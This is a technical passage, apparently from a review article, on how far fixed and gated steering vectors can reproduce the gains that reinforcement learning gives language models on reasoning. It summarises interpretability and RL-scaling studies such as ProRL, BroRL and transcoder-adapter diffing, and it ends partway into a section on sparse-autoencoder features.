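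Attention normally moves information between tokens, but a constant vector can pass through it without doing so. A head outputs a weighted average of the values at the current and earlier positions. Write $V$ for the values, one row per token, and $A$ for the attention weights, which sum to 1 in each row. Adding the same vector $c$ to every value gives

$$A(V + \mathbf{1}c^\top) = AV + \mathbf{1}c^\top$$

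Every output shifts by $c$, whatever the head attends to. Apart from the effect of normalization, this is the same as adding a constant just before the MLP. A vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at that point reached 38.8%, at least as good as the original. A vector added there promoted "To", words about the process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and line breaks and comment marks in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that some of these changes may keep the model from ending its answer too soon.

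Llama's vector also kept about 70% of its gain when it was added after attention. No single attention head accounted for the remaining 30% or so, so several may contribute together. Still, a vector trained between attention and the MLP scored 19.9%, about the same as the 20.1% for one that passed through both.

### How much of the gain is format

Part of the accuracy gained in these experiments comes from less random sampling and a better opening, neither of which requires training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 14.3% with sampling, 24.8% with greedy decoding, and about 35% when "To" is also added to the prompt. The fully trained model scores 46.0% with greedy decoding, so the two changes cover about two thirds of the gap between 14.3% and 46.0%. For Llama, greedy decoding alone covers 59% of the equivalent gap.

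The answer format matters even more for the weakest starting scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on GSM8K in Sinii and colleagues' tests, but 68.5% in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, where the prompt included four worked examples, so it could already solve most of the problems. The examples show the model how to lay out an answer, and Sinii and colleagues' reward gave credit only for answers in a box.

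If the baseline is 68.5% instead of 0.6%, full training adds about 10 points and the vectors add about 5, so the vectors' share of the gain drops from 94% to about half. The comparison is rough because Sinii and colleagues tested on a sample of 500 GSM8K problems and used a different prompt.

Format explains only part of the improvement, however. On MATH, the same model scores 35.0% with examples and 51.4% with the vectors. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best single vector reached 43.9% with greedy decoding, compared with about 35% from adding "To". A fixed vector can evidently improve the rest of a solution as well as its first word. Gains from format probably come early in training, so they may make up a smaller share of the total in longer runs.

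### Moving vectors between models

If the vectors capture something general about mathematical reasoning, they should also work in closely related models. Sinii and colleagues tested this by transferring full sets of vectors, one per layer, between models in the same family with the same width and number of layers. In the next table, 100% means that the transferred vectors helped a model as much as vectors trained on it.

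| Vectors trained on | Added to | Qwen2.5-1.5B family | Qwen2.5-7B family | Llama-3.1-8B family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Instruct model | 94% | 55% | 74% |
| Instruct model | Pretrained model | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Pretrained model | Math model | 36% | 32% | no such model |
| Math model | Pretrained model | 32% | 74% | no such model |
| Instruct model | Math model | 21% | 5% | no such model |
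| Math model | Instruct model | 31% | −34% | no such model |

Vectors transferred better from a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version than in the other direction, but some of the percentages come from very small differences. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 3.1 points from its own vectors, so 55% of that gain is 1.7 points and −34% is a loss of one point.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning largely preserves the directions associated with better maths performance. Their results for Llama suggest that the prompt template matters too. In the table, both Llama models use the same template, and the pretrained model's vectors raised the Instruct model from 3.3% to 17.0%. With the different template used in the main experiments, the Instruct model started at 11.8%, and the same vectors left it at 11.7%. Its own vectors raised it to 26.1%, so it did have room to improve.

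At least in this family, much of what transfers seems to be a way of answering well under one particular template. Something similar may be true of the Qwen vectors, since those from the pretrained 7B model raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 9 points, slightly less than adding the word "To" did.

### Why Llama gains less from vectors

Vectors fall short most clearly with the pretrained Llama model. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that, with TinyLoRA, Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen models.

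The architecture probably isn't the main reason, because vectors matched full training in the instruction-tuned Llama on the same DeepScaleR problems. The models also differed in how much they could do beforehand. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, as Morris and colleagues suggest, and the instruction-tuned Llama had already learned to write out solutions. The pretrained Llama had the most left to learn, but it learned little even with full training, reaching only 11.5% on the six benchmarks.

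## What a fixed vector leaves out

Suppose the right change to a model's hidden state is $+u$ in half of all contexts and $-u$ in the other half. The fixed vector with the lowest mean squared error is the average of the two, which is zero, so adding it changes nothing. A gated vector can produce the right change in every context if some direction $v$ gives $v^\top x = 1$ where the right change is $+u$ and $v^\top x = -1$ where it is $-u$.

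Real cases are rarely this extreme. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the correction the model needs in context $x$, and $\mu$ for the average correction. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues derive the share of the correction that the best fixed vector can supply:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta(x)-\mu\rVert^2}$$

The formula holds for small changes, and it measures length by how strongly each direction affects the model's output. A fixed vector works fairly well when the needed push varies only in strength across contexts, but poorly when its sign varies. If the push is always along $u$, with a strength of 1 in half of the contexts and 3 in the others, the share is 80%. If it is $+u$ in three quarters of contexts and $-u$ in the rest, the average is $u/2$ and the share is 25%.

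### Why RL might need opposite pushes

Reasoning RL can easily call for opposite pushes. Under the ideal update with a KL penalty, Cai and colleagues show that the probability of a next token $w$ after the text $x$ changes by the factor

$$\frac{p^*(w\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)} = \frac{1+c\,\nu(x,w)}{1+c\,\nu(x)}, \qquad c = e^{1/\beta}-1$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the base model's chance of reaching a right answer from $x$, and $\nu(x,w)$ is its chance after it also writes $w$. If $\beta = 0.25$, $c$ is about 54. After a faulty calculation, the base model might succeed 60% of the time if it writes "Wait" and 20% if it writes "So". The update then multiplies the odds of "Wait" against "So" by about 2.8. After a sound calculation, these success rates might be reversed, and the update would divide the odds by about 2.8.

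Cai and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward does not force these changes to align across contexts. If a fixed vector recovers most of RL's gain, that is a fact about particular models and tasks, not a consequence of how RL works.

Later layers can also give a fixed steering vector opposite effects in different contexts. The MLPs in Llama and Qwen models multiply pairs of signals. Suppose the frozen model already has a signal $c$ that is 1 in some contexts and −1 in others, and a later MLP multiplies $c$ by another signal. If a steering vector raises that other signal by 1, the product goes up by 1 where $c = 1$ and down by 1 where $c = -1$. The frozen weights do the gating, so this works only if the base model already distinguishes the two contexts and some layers remain between the vector and the output.

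### Matching a weight update with a vector

The algebra in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* shows when a vector can stand in for trained weights. The MLPs in question compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. If training changes $W_g$ and $W_u$, the two signals inside the brackets shift by $(\Delta W_g)h$ and $(\Delta W_u)h$. Adding a vector $s$ to the input shifts them by $W_g s$ and $W_u s$. To have the same effect, for small changes, $s$ must satisfy

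$$W_g s = (\Delta W_g)h, \qquad W_u s = (\Delta W_u)h$$

Only the right-hand sides depend on $h$, so a fixed $s$ can't match the trained weights unless training shifted these signals by nearly the same amount for every input. Adila and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory and most of their experiments by letting the shift depend on $h$.

One set of experiments tested a version with one fixed vector at the end of every layer and another with one gated vector per layer. The next table shows how many points each version fell short of full supervised fine-tuning, averaged over six tasks ranging from yes-or-no questions to arithmetic.

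| Model | Fixed vectors | Gated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Gating helped in three of the four models, though gated vectors also have about twice as many trained parameters, which may account for some of the difference. With Qwen3-4B on ListOps, a test of long-range dependencies, both gated and ungated vectors fell 12 to 14 points short, so one gated direction per layer wasn't enough there. The paper's only RL experiment used adapters with eight input-dependent directions per layer, so it didn't test fixed vectors.

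### Imitating an RL-trained teacher

Cai and colleagues tested whether fixed vectors could reproduce the effects of RL. They used five models that had already been fine-tuned: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion. They trained a copy of each model with GRPO or DAPO on mathematics, science questions, programming or following instructions, and used it as a teacher. Then they froze the original model and trained one vector in each of layers 5 to 20 so that the model would imitate the teacher. For Qwen3-4B, they trained 40,960 numbers, about one for every 100,000 weights in the model.

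Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors with rewards, whereas these vectors were trained with the teacher, either on answers the steered model wrote (on-policy distillation) or on answers the teacher wrote.

On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from full RL training. For vectors trained on the model's own answers, recovery was measured on the training problems, but it was similarly high on separate test problems for vectors trained on the teacher's answers. Sinii and colleagues found much the same using rewards and no teacher, so the result probably doesn't depend on how the vectors are trained.

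How well the vectors work depends on the teacher. When Cai and colleagues kept the same student but replaced the RL-trained teacher with models that hadn't come from RL on that student, the vectors did much worse, and in some settings accuracy collapsed. They also compared vectors with LoRA and full training at three distances between teacher and student, using worked solutions from larger models such as Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. All three methods did about equally well when the distance was small, but when it was large, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors.

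The formula for $\rho$ suggests why. *Sparse but Critical* found that an RL-trained teacher matches its student at most tokens. Where they differ, the same few corrections may recur. A teacher with a different training history differs from the student in wording, layout, facts and methods, and each difference needs its own correction. Suppose the average correction has length 1. The best fixed vector then supplies 86% of what the student needs if individual corrections typically differ from the average by 0.4, but only 10% if they typically differ by 3.

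The variety of the corrections matters rather than their size, since doubling every correction leaves $\rho$ unchanged. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't tie a larger gap to a need for input-dependent changes. Matching a distant teacher might still take much the same correction everywhere. The teachers in these experiments differed in knowledge and style as well as distance, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three. Its result does agree with that of Venhoff and colleagues, whose hybrid model recovered far more of the gap for models trained with RL than for distilled ones.

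The gap recovered is also different from $\rho$. The 85% is a share of the accuracy gain, so it doesn't mean that 85% of the change in the network is constant.

### Near the output

Cai and colleagues trained one layer at a time to see where fixed vectors fail. Full training and LoRA worked well at every depth they tried. Fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but did worse near the output, where they stopped improving early and didn't catch up even with more training.

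Gradients near the output were about as large as those in the early layers, so a weak training signal does not explain why fixed vectors failed to work better in the last layers. Each token contributes its own gradient to the vector, and these contributions agreed more near the output. The average cosine similarity between two tokens' contributions was about 0.14 there and only 0.019 in lower layers. Agreement between tokens therefore cannot be all that determines how well a fixed vector works.

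Cai and colleagues then replaced the fixed vector with

$$h' = h + b\,\sigma(a^\top h)$$

The direction $b$ is fixed, and the gate $\sigma(a^\top h)$ scales it at each token by a value between 0 and 1. The gate can switch $b$ off but can't reverse it. Even so, it brought the model's probabilities closer to the teacher's and raised the model's score at all four late layers tested. Replacing the gate with a constant, while keeping the number of trained parameters the same, eliminated the improvement, so the benefit came from varying the strength and not from extra parameters. With 16 gated directions, the score came close to that of full training in the same layer.

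In the lower and middle layers, the learned gates had values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Near the output, most values were close to either 0 or 1, so the gates worked more like switches.

The words that the fixed vectors promote suggest which behaviour needed to be switched on and off during a solution. Cai and colleagues multiplied each vector by the model's output matrix, as Ward and colleagues had done with the backtracking direction. Vectors from lower and middle layers gave unrelated word fragments and symbols, and the resulting distribution was about as diffuse as a random vector's. From about layer 26 onwards, the top words increasingly included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". These late vectors are the easiest to interpret but among the least useful. "Wait" helps at some points in a solution and does harm at others, and when a vector is added this late,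 the model has few layers left in which to distinguish them.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues' vector at the second-to-last layer clearly outperformed the one at the last layer, so even one more layer of processing seems to help.

### Where the useful directions lie

A model's hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Cai and colleagues ran each base model on text and defined a layer's principal subspace as the 10% of directions along which its hidden states varied most. (These differ from the principal directions in the three-gate theory, which belong to weight matrices.) They measured how much of each steering vector's squared length, or energy, lay in this subspace. Across four science topics, the trained vectors had 1% to 2% of their energy there, compared with about 10% expected for a random vector.

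They also forced the vectors to lie within the top 30% of directions. The share of energy in the top tenth of directions then rose to about 15%, but accuracy barely improved. So these vectors work at least partly through directions in which the base model's activity varies little. Activation shifts during RL are also normally small in the principal subspace, and Cai and colleagues link an increase there to training collapse.

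A fixed vector captures only averages, so RL may change the principal subspace in ways that the vector can't show, because changes of opposite sign in different contexts cancel out. Suppose the needed corrections are (3, 1) in half of all contexts and (−3, 1) in the other half, and that the first coordinate is the principal one. The best fixed vector is (0, 1), which has no energy in the principal subspace, even though 90% of each correction's energy lies there. Cai and colleagues give a version of this example.

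The result also does not follow from the claim that RL avoids the principal directions of the weights. A layer can turn a weight change outside those directions into an activation shift along the directions in which activations vary most, depending on its inputs and how it mixes them.

### Eight different vectors that work

A vector that recovers most of RL's gain may not be the only one that can. Cai and colleagues tested this by training one vector in each layer, freezing them, and then training further sets in turn, with each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones in its layer. They evaluated each set on its own. With the distilled 1.5B model on science questions, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth scored 62.0%. Scores generally fell from one set to the next, and fell faster in smaller models. The 5.5-point drop could still be a large share of RL's gain, depending on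 the unsteered model's score.

This doesn't mean that RL made eight separate changes. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, the output has two numbers, $x$ and $x + y$, and the required change is to raise both outputs by 1. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state does this exactly. The best perpendicular vector, (0, 1), raises only the second output, which removes half of the squared error. Two perpendicular vectors can therefore both help produce the same single change.

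Later layers of a deep network can turn quite different changes to its activations into similar ones. Sinii and colleagues saw something like this with vectors trained at different layers, most of which shifted the last layer's state in similar directions. So we can't estimate how many dimensions RL's change has by counting useful orthogonal vectors.

The vectors emerge in a fairly repeatable order. For a given task and base model, each vector learned from a fully trained teacher resembled the vector at the same position in the order learned from a LoRA-trained teacher. The two ways of imitating the teacher also produced similar vectors at each position. Since many other vectors would work nearly as well, this consistency probably reflects which directions are easiest to find in training.

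Cai and colleagues also compared vectors across physics, chemistry, materials and biology. They trained a teacher on each topic, summed the cosine similarities between the first four vectors for pairs of topics, and compared the sums with how well training on one topic transferred to the other. Topics with more similar vectors had more transfer, and a linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.91. However, they measured only six of the twelve combinations of training and test topic, and several of the six share a teacher. The similarity between two topics is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on physics might help with chemistry more than the reverse.

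### Thousands of gated vectors in a distilled model

Accuracy figures show how far a vector gets, but not what the trained network does instead. To look at that directly, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from it by distillation, without reasoning RL. They put the base model's MLPs back into the distilled model and trained a small network beside each one to supply the difference:

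$$T(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top x + b_i)\,d_i + d_0$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each term, called a feature, adds its direction $d_i$ only when the input points far enough along $e_i$. The adapter is therefore a sum of gated vectors plus one fixed vector, $d_0$. Each of the 28 layers had 8,192 features, and training penalized activity so that only about 0.1 to 10 per layer were active at a typical token.

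These adapters reproduced the distilled model quite closely. The base model's top choice for the next token differed from the distilled model's 39.2% of the time. A mixed model, with the distilled model's attention and the base model's MLPs, differed 28.5% of the time, and adding the adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%. With the adapters, the mixed model wrote answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the distilled model's accuracy gain. Without them, it wrote short answers and showed little sign of reasoning, so the MLP changes are necessary, but they may not be sufficient because the distilled model's attention was in place throughout.

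A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them. It classified only 8.6% as related to reasoning, 37% as related to technical subjects, and about 48% as related to general language. Hu and colleagues suggest that more of the change may come from subject knowledge than from new ways of reasoning. The count is weak evidence for this, since a few features could matter more than thousands of others. Their suggestion is also more plausible for distillation, which trains a model on everything another model writes, than for RL.

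They traced one example in detail, in which the model correctly found that the answer to a problem was 21 + 49 = 70 and then wrote "Wait". Almost all of the new computation behind this word came from output features, which promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and template features, which respond to formatting tokens in the prompt. The number 70 made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or represent doubt. The output features relied mainly on representations that the base model already had, which fits Ward and colleagues' finding about backtracking.

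The two groups contain 5,623 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing both cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the average answer from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. The next table shows what happened when Hu and colleagues added the groups to the mixed model, which hardly ever wrote "wait".

| Features added | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
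|---|---|
| Template features | 0.2 |
| Output features | 1.5 |
| Both | 8.2 |

Increasing the template features and the output features together had almost five times the sum of their separate effects, so the two groups must interact. Template features are active at the same places in every prompt, so they probably send much the same signal each time, a little like a fixed vector. The output features then respond to both that signal and the current text.

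A single fixed vector lacks this structure, but that doesn't prove a fixed vector would fail. The controls were random sets of up to 50,000 features, which had smaller effects, and not a trained steering vector. Running the adapters with only their fixed part $d_0$ would test this. The sparsest adapter averages fewer than three active features per token across the whole network, so $d_0$ could account for much of its effect.

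### One feature for using tools

RL can also produce a change that is concentrated in one place. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B that RL had taught to call external tools. They trained a single dictionary of features on the hidden states of both this model and its base model, with some features reserved for each. In a test of 40 prompts, multiplying the activity of one feature reserved for the RL model by 32 raised the share of prompts on which that model chose the right tool by 65 percentage points.

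The push is proportional to the feature's activity, so this too is a gated vector. Shportko and colleagues compared it with other features scaled in the same way, not with a constant push. They also applied it to the RL-trained model, and amplifying a change that training has already made is easier than producing it in the base model. When they passed the base model's states through the shared dictionary without amplifying anything, the model went from never choosing the right tool to choosing it 6.8% of the time, but it never wrote the call in the required format.

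### Attention heads that carry an RL shift

The most direct evidence about heads in RL-trained models comes from *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They used Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which Alibaba had already trained to answer either in a thinking mode, with long reasoning, or in a non-thinking mode, where the prompt ends with an empty block in place of the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained these models on mathematics in the non-thinking mode, using GRPO with LoRA.

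After 67 RL steps, the 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems had risen from 17% to 43%, and its answers had grown from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The original model already scored 74% in thinking mode, and the researchers argue that RL mostly reactivated this mode. When they multiplied the weight change by up to 3 without further training, accuracy rose to 72%, still below the original model's thinking-mode score. Up to 51% of the answers then contained the marker that closes a block of reasoning, although the model hadn't opened one. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 non-thinking answers.

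The researchers tried a single direction as an explanation, using the average difference between the original model's states in the two modes on the same text. By the end of training, RL had moved the 8B model 56% of the way along this direction, but about as far at right angles to it. The researchers also built an eight-dimensional subspace from this direction and seven others that capture how the difference varies from token to token. While one model generated an answer, the other processed the same text. At every layer except the last, the researchers replaced the generating model's component in the subspace with the other model's.

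| Eight dimensions exchanged | RL gain removed from trained model | RL gain passed to original model |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 22% | 25% |
| Random directions | −3% | 10% |

Exchanging only the single direction removed 22% of the gain. This is notably small, since the exchanged component could take a different value at every token and so had more freedom than a fixed vector. But the direction was an average that had not been optimized for accuracy, so a trained vector might have done better. The test was also small, with a total gain of 40 correct answers out of 180, and the 22% represents about nine of those 40.

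To find out how the model detects which mode it is in, Zhu and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the empty block. About 90% of heads gave it less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it 10% or more. They then stopped the most attentive 5% of heads from attending to the block. Without any RL, this moved the original 8B model 78% of the way along the thinking direction. Doing the same to a random 5% of heads moved it 3% of the way.

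The change from RL passes through some of the same heads. When the researchers gave the original 8B model one head's output from the trained model, its state moved 44% as far along the thinking direction as RL had moved it. The figure was 37% for the same head in the 4B model and 54% for a different head in the 1.7B model. In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attend most to the empty block. These figures measure movement along the thinking direction on fixed text, not how much accuracy each head accounts for.

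Such a head does something close to gating. The block's contents stay the same within one answer, so the head can only vary how strongly it passes them on. A fixed vector might imitate this well if the trained model attends less to the block throughout the answer, but less well if it does so only at certain points.

Cai and colleagues also trained and tested their Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, so these findings affect how to interpret their results. Part of the 85% recovery in those models may come from vectors restoring the thinking mode Alibaba had already trained, which is easier than reproducing a new ability. The distilled models in the same study kept their thinking mode on, so this explanation doesn't cover them, but they had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before RL began.

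## What changes when training runs for thousands of steps

A fixed vector might recover most of the gain from a short training run but much less of what the model learns later. Early in a run, accuracy can rise because the model adopts the right answer format, samples less randomly or makes more use of behaviors it already had. If RL eventually teaches the model something that no fixed vector can reproduce, it should be easier to find after thousands of steps, once these early gains have run out.

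### How NVIDIA trained ProRL

NVIDIA developed ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, to find out whether a model keeps improving over thousands of steps. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by training on R1's solutions. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) lists 136,000 training problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 on following instructions. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate problems and check the answers.

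The team had to adjust the training as it ran. When they extended the first stage, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. The penalty for drifting from a reference copy of itself also tended to grow until it left little room for further learning. They therefore periodically replaced the reference with the current model and reset the optimizer's state. Over eight stages, they also added data, penalized answers that never ended, and changed both the number of answers per problem and the maximum answer length. These changes make it hard to tell how much of a late gain came from the extra steps alone.

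NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* counts 2,000 steps for the first version and 3,000 for the second, so the usual figure of more than 3,000 fits the second version better. In the first version, each step included four weight updates and used at least 4,096 answers. That makes about 8,000 updates and at least 8 million answers in total, which is fewer updates than R1-Zero had but more answers. (*Scaling Up RL* mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but its roughly 500 hours of training would leave less than 20 seconds for each.)

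The first version gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from correct formatting. The starting model put its answers in a LaTeX box instead of the tags the prompt asked for, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On harder puzzles, including games and abstract patterns, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

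### Problems gained and lost

NVIDIA reports that ProRL reaches strong pass rates on tasks where the base model always failed. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked this claim on individual questions. They sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the benchmark, and counted a question as solved if at least one answer was correct. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked on ProRL.

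| Model and questions | Both solve | Only ProRL solves | Only the base model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, maths | 1,355 | 5 | 56 | 131 |
| ProRL v1, other | 1,045 | 31 | 107 | 674 |
| ProRL v2, maths | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL v2, other | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

Each version solved 2,436 questions, compared with 2,563 for the base model. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both counts were 12 higher than the first version's.

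The results differ a lot between tasks:

- **ProRL stays ahead.** On three kinds of puzzle, the first version solved more than the base model even at the largest number of samples. They are arc_1d (finding the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells), boxnet (planning how robot arms should move boxes) and graph_color_vertex20 (colouring a network of 20 points so that no two linked points match).
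- **The base model catches up.** On nine other kinds of puzzle, both models eventually solved everything. On a hard set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% with one attempt and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100%.
- **The base model overtakes.** On leg_counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024. Puzzles about family relationships and powers of numbers showed the same reversal. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems with 8,192 attempts and ProRL 83.3%.

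The AIME result is weak evidence about reasoning, because even random guessing would almost certainly hit the right number at least once in 8,192 attempts. ProRL may simply make fewer lucky guesses, rather than having lost methods for solving problems, and the same could be true of some other losses. A random colouring of a 20-point network almost never works, so luck is a less likely explanation for ProRL's lead on that task.

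Even so, the base model may still have had a small chance of solving the questions it "never solved". If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). Some questions that both models solve very rarely will also switch columns by chance. But chance alone wouldn't explain why the losses outnumber the gains by more than three to one.

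Wu and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. For the olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of R1's solutions was 1.41 under the base model and 1.28 under ProRL. The base model already predicted most of the words fairly well, although a few unlikely steps could have been enough to keep it from solving the problems. Perplexity rose on problems that the base model solved but ProRL did not. On AIME 2024, for instance, it went from 1.70 to 2.12 for Claude's solutions.

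ProRL therefore gives some evidence that long training can make a few kinds of problem solvable in practice, and much better evidence that it makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

### Training beyond 3,000 steps

More steps of the same training soon stopped helping. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the second version of ProRL with either 16 answers per problem, as before, or 512. The table shows average scores and the number of answers generated.

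| Extra training | Answers generated | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (step 3,000) | none | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 steps, 16 per problem | 4.4 million | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 steps, 16 per problem | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 107 steps, 512 per problem | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 191 steps, 512 per problem | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

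To explain why more answers per problem might help, Liu and colleagues analyse a single update to the probabilities of individual tokens. Let $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ be the total probabilities of all right and all wrong tokens. With $N$ samples, a learning rate of $\eta$, and rewards $R_+$ and $R_-$ for right and wrong tokens, $Q_+$ changes by

$$\Delta Q_+ = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_+-S)\,Q_-A + (S-R_-)\,Q_+B + S\,(Q_+U_- - Q_-U_+)\Big]$$

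$A$ and $B$ are the sums of squared probabilities of the right and wrong tokens in the sample, and $U_+$ and $U_-$ are the same sums for unsampled tokens. $S$ is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability. Only the third term can be negative, because when $S$ is positive the update takes probability away from right tokens that the model didn't sample.

In a sample of size $N$, a token with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the missed sums on average, so larger samples shrink the third term. A token with a 1% chance of being drawn has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, but only a 0.6% chance of not appearing in 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, small samples made some correct tokens less likely, while very large samples made every correct token more likely.

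The theory covers one token and one step, and the measured improvement is small. With about the same total number of generated answers, training with 512 answers per problem scored 0.6 points higher than training with 16 in maths and code, and 1.3 points higher on puzzles. This shows that the plateau was partly due to the method. But because the scores are for single attempts, they don't show that the model could solve new kinds of problem. In an earlier test, Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

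### Common answers first, rare answers later

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that training first narrows a model's range of answers, then widens it again if the run is long enough. At first, training reinforces good answers that the model already writes often. Once those are close to their maximum probability, it starts to reinforce better answers that were initially rare.

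Their argument uses the average change in a token's logit. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, their formula simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\,\big(r(v)-\bar r\big)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the token's probability, $r(v)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. A rare token's probability changes slowly, even if its reward is high, because $\pi(v)$ is small.

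Suppose a model can start a solution in three ways. A common method works half the time, a rare method always works, and a third never works. The table shows the update to each logit, leaving out the learning rate.

| | Common method | Rare method | Failing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability early in training | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Push early in training | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.14 |
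| Probability later | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Push later | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.01 |

Early on, training reinforces the common method most. Later, the average reward reaches 0.53, which is more than the common method earns, so training starts to suppress that method in favour of the rare one.

The second stage depends on the rare method being better than the common one. If both always work, they have the same advantage, so the common method's probability grows faster. The updates to both shrink to zero as the average reward approaches 1, and nothing then brings the rare method back. The model also has to sample the rare method occasionally, or training can't reinforce it. So the theory gives a reason why long training could replace an unreliable method with a better one, but it doesn't predict that every long run will recover lost variety.

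Yao and colleagues saw both stages in a simulation with three possible actions. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, using ordinary GRPO and a variant that learns only from below-average answers. GRPO matched the base model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 (46.7%) and exceeded it on AIME 2024 (73.3% against 66.7%), but fell below it on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge (90.6% against 100%). The variant reached 66.7% on AIME 2025, solving six more problems than either the base model or GRPO.

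These results show that the choice of algorithm affects how many problems a model can still solve. But they compare models after training, so they don't show rare answers catching up late in a run. The variety of the model's output did fall and then rise again with the variant, as the theory suggests, while it fell sharply with ordinary GRPO.

Studies that tracked coverage during training mostly found that it fell late in the run instead of recovering. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, pass@256 was still falling when training ended, and in Yue and colleagues' run it fell throughout. Wu and colleagues found that coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through training but ended lower than it began.

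Yue and colleagues' run lasted only 450 steps, so coverage might have recovered later. However, the two ProRL versions solved the same number of questions after 2,000 and 3,000 steps. A decline can also be avoided. When Nguyen and colleagues concentrated training on problems the model was unlikely to solve, pass@k at large $k$ improved throughout. The choice of training problems and samples may therefore matter more than the number of steps.

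### Format first, then some reasoning

Coverage can't show what changed inside the model. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed the internal features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, through 600 steps of RL on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the base model and its RL checkpoints together. Each of its 12,288 features then stood for the same direction at every checkpoint, so they could measure how much its average activity changed:

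$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

Here $\bar a_f(t)$ is the average activity of feature $f$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step.

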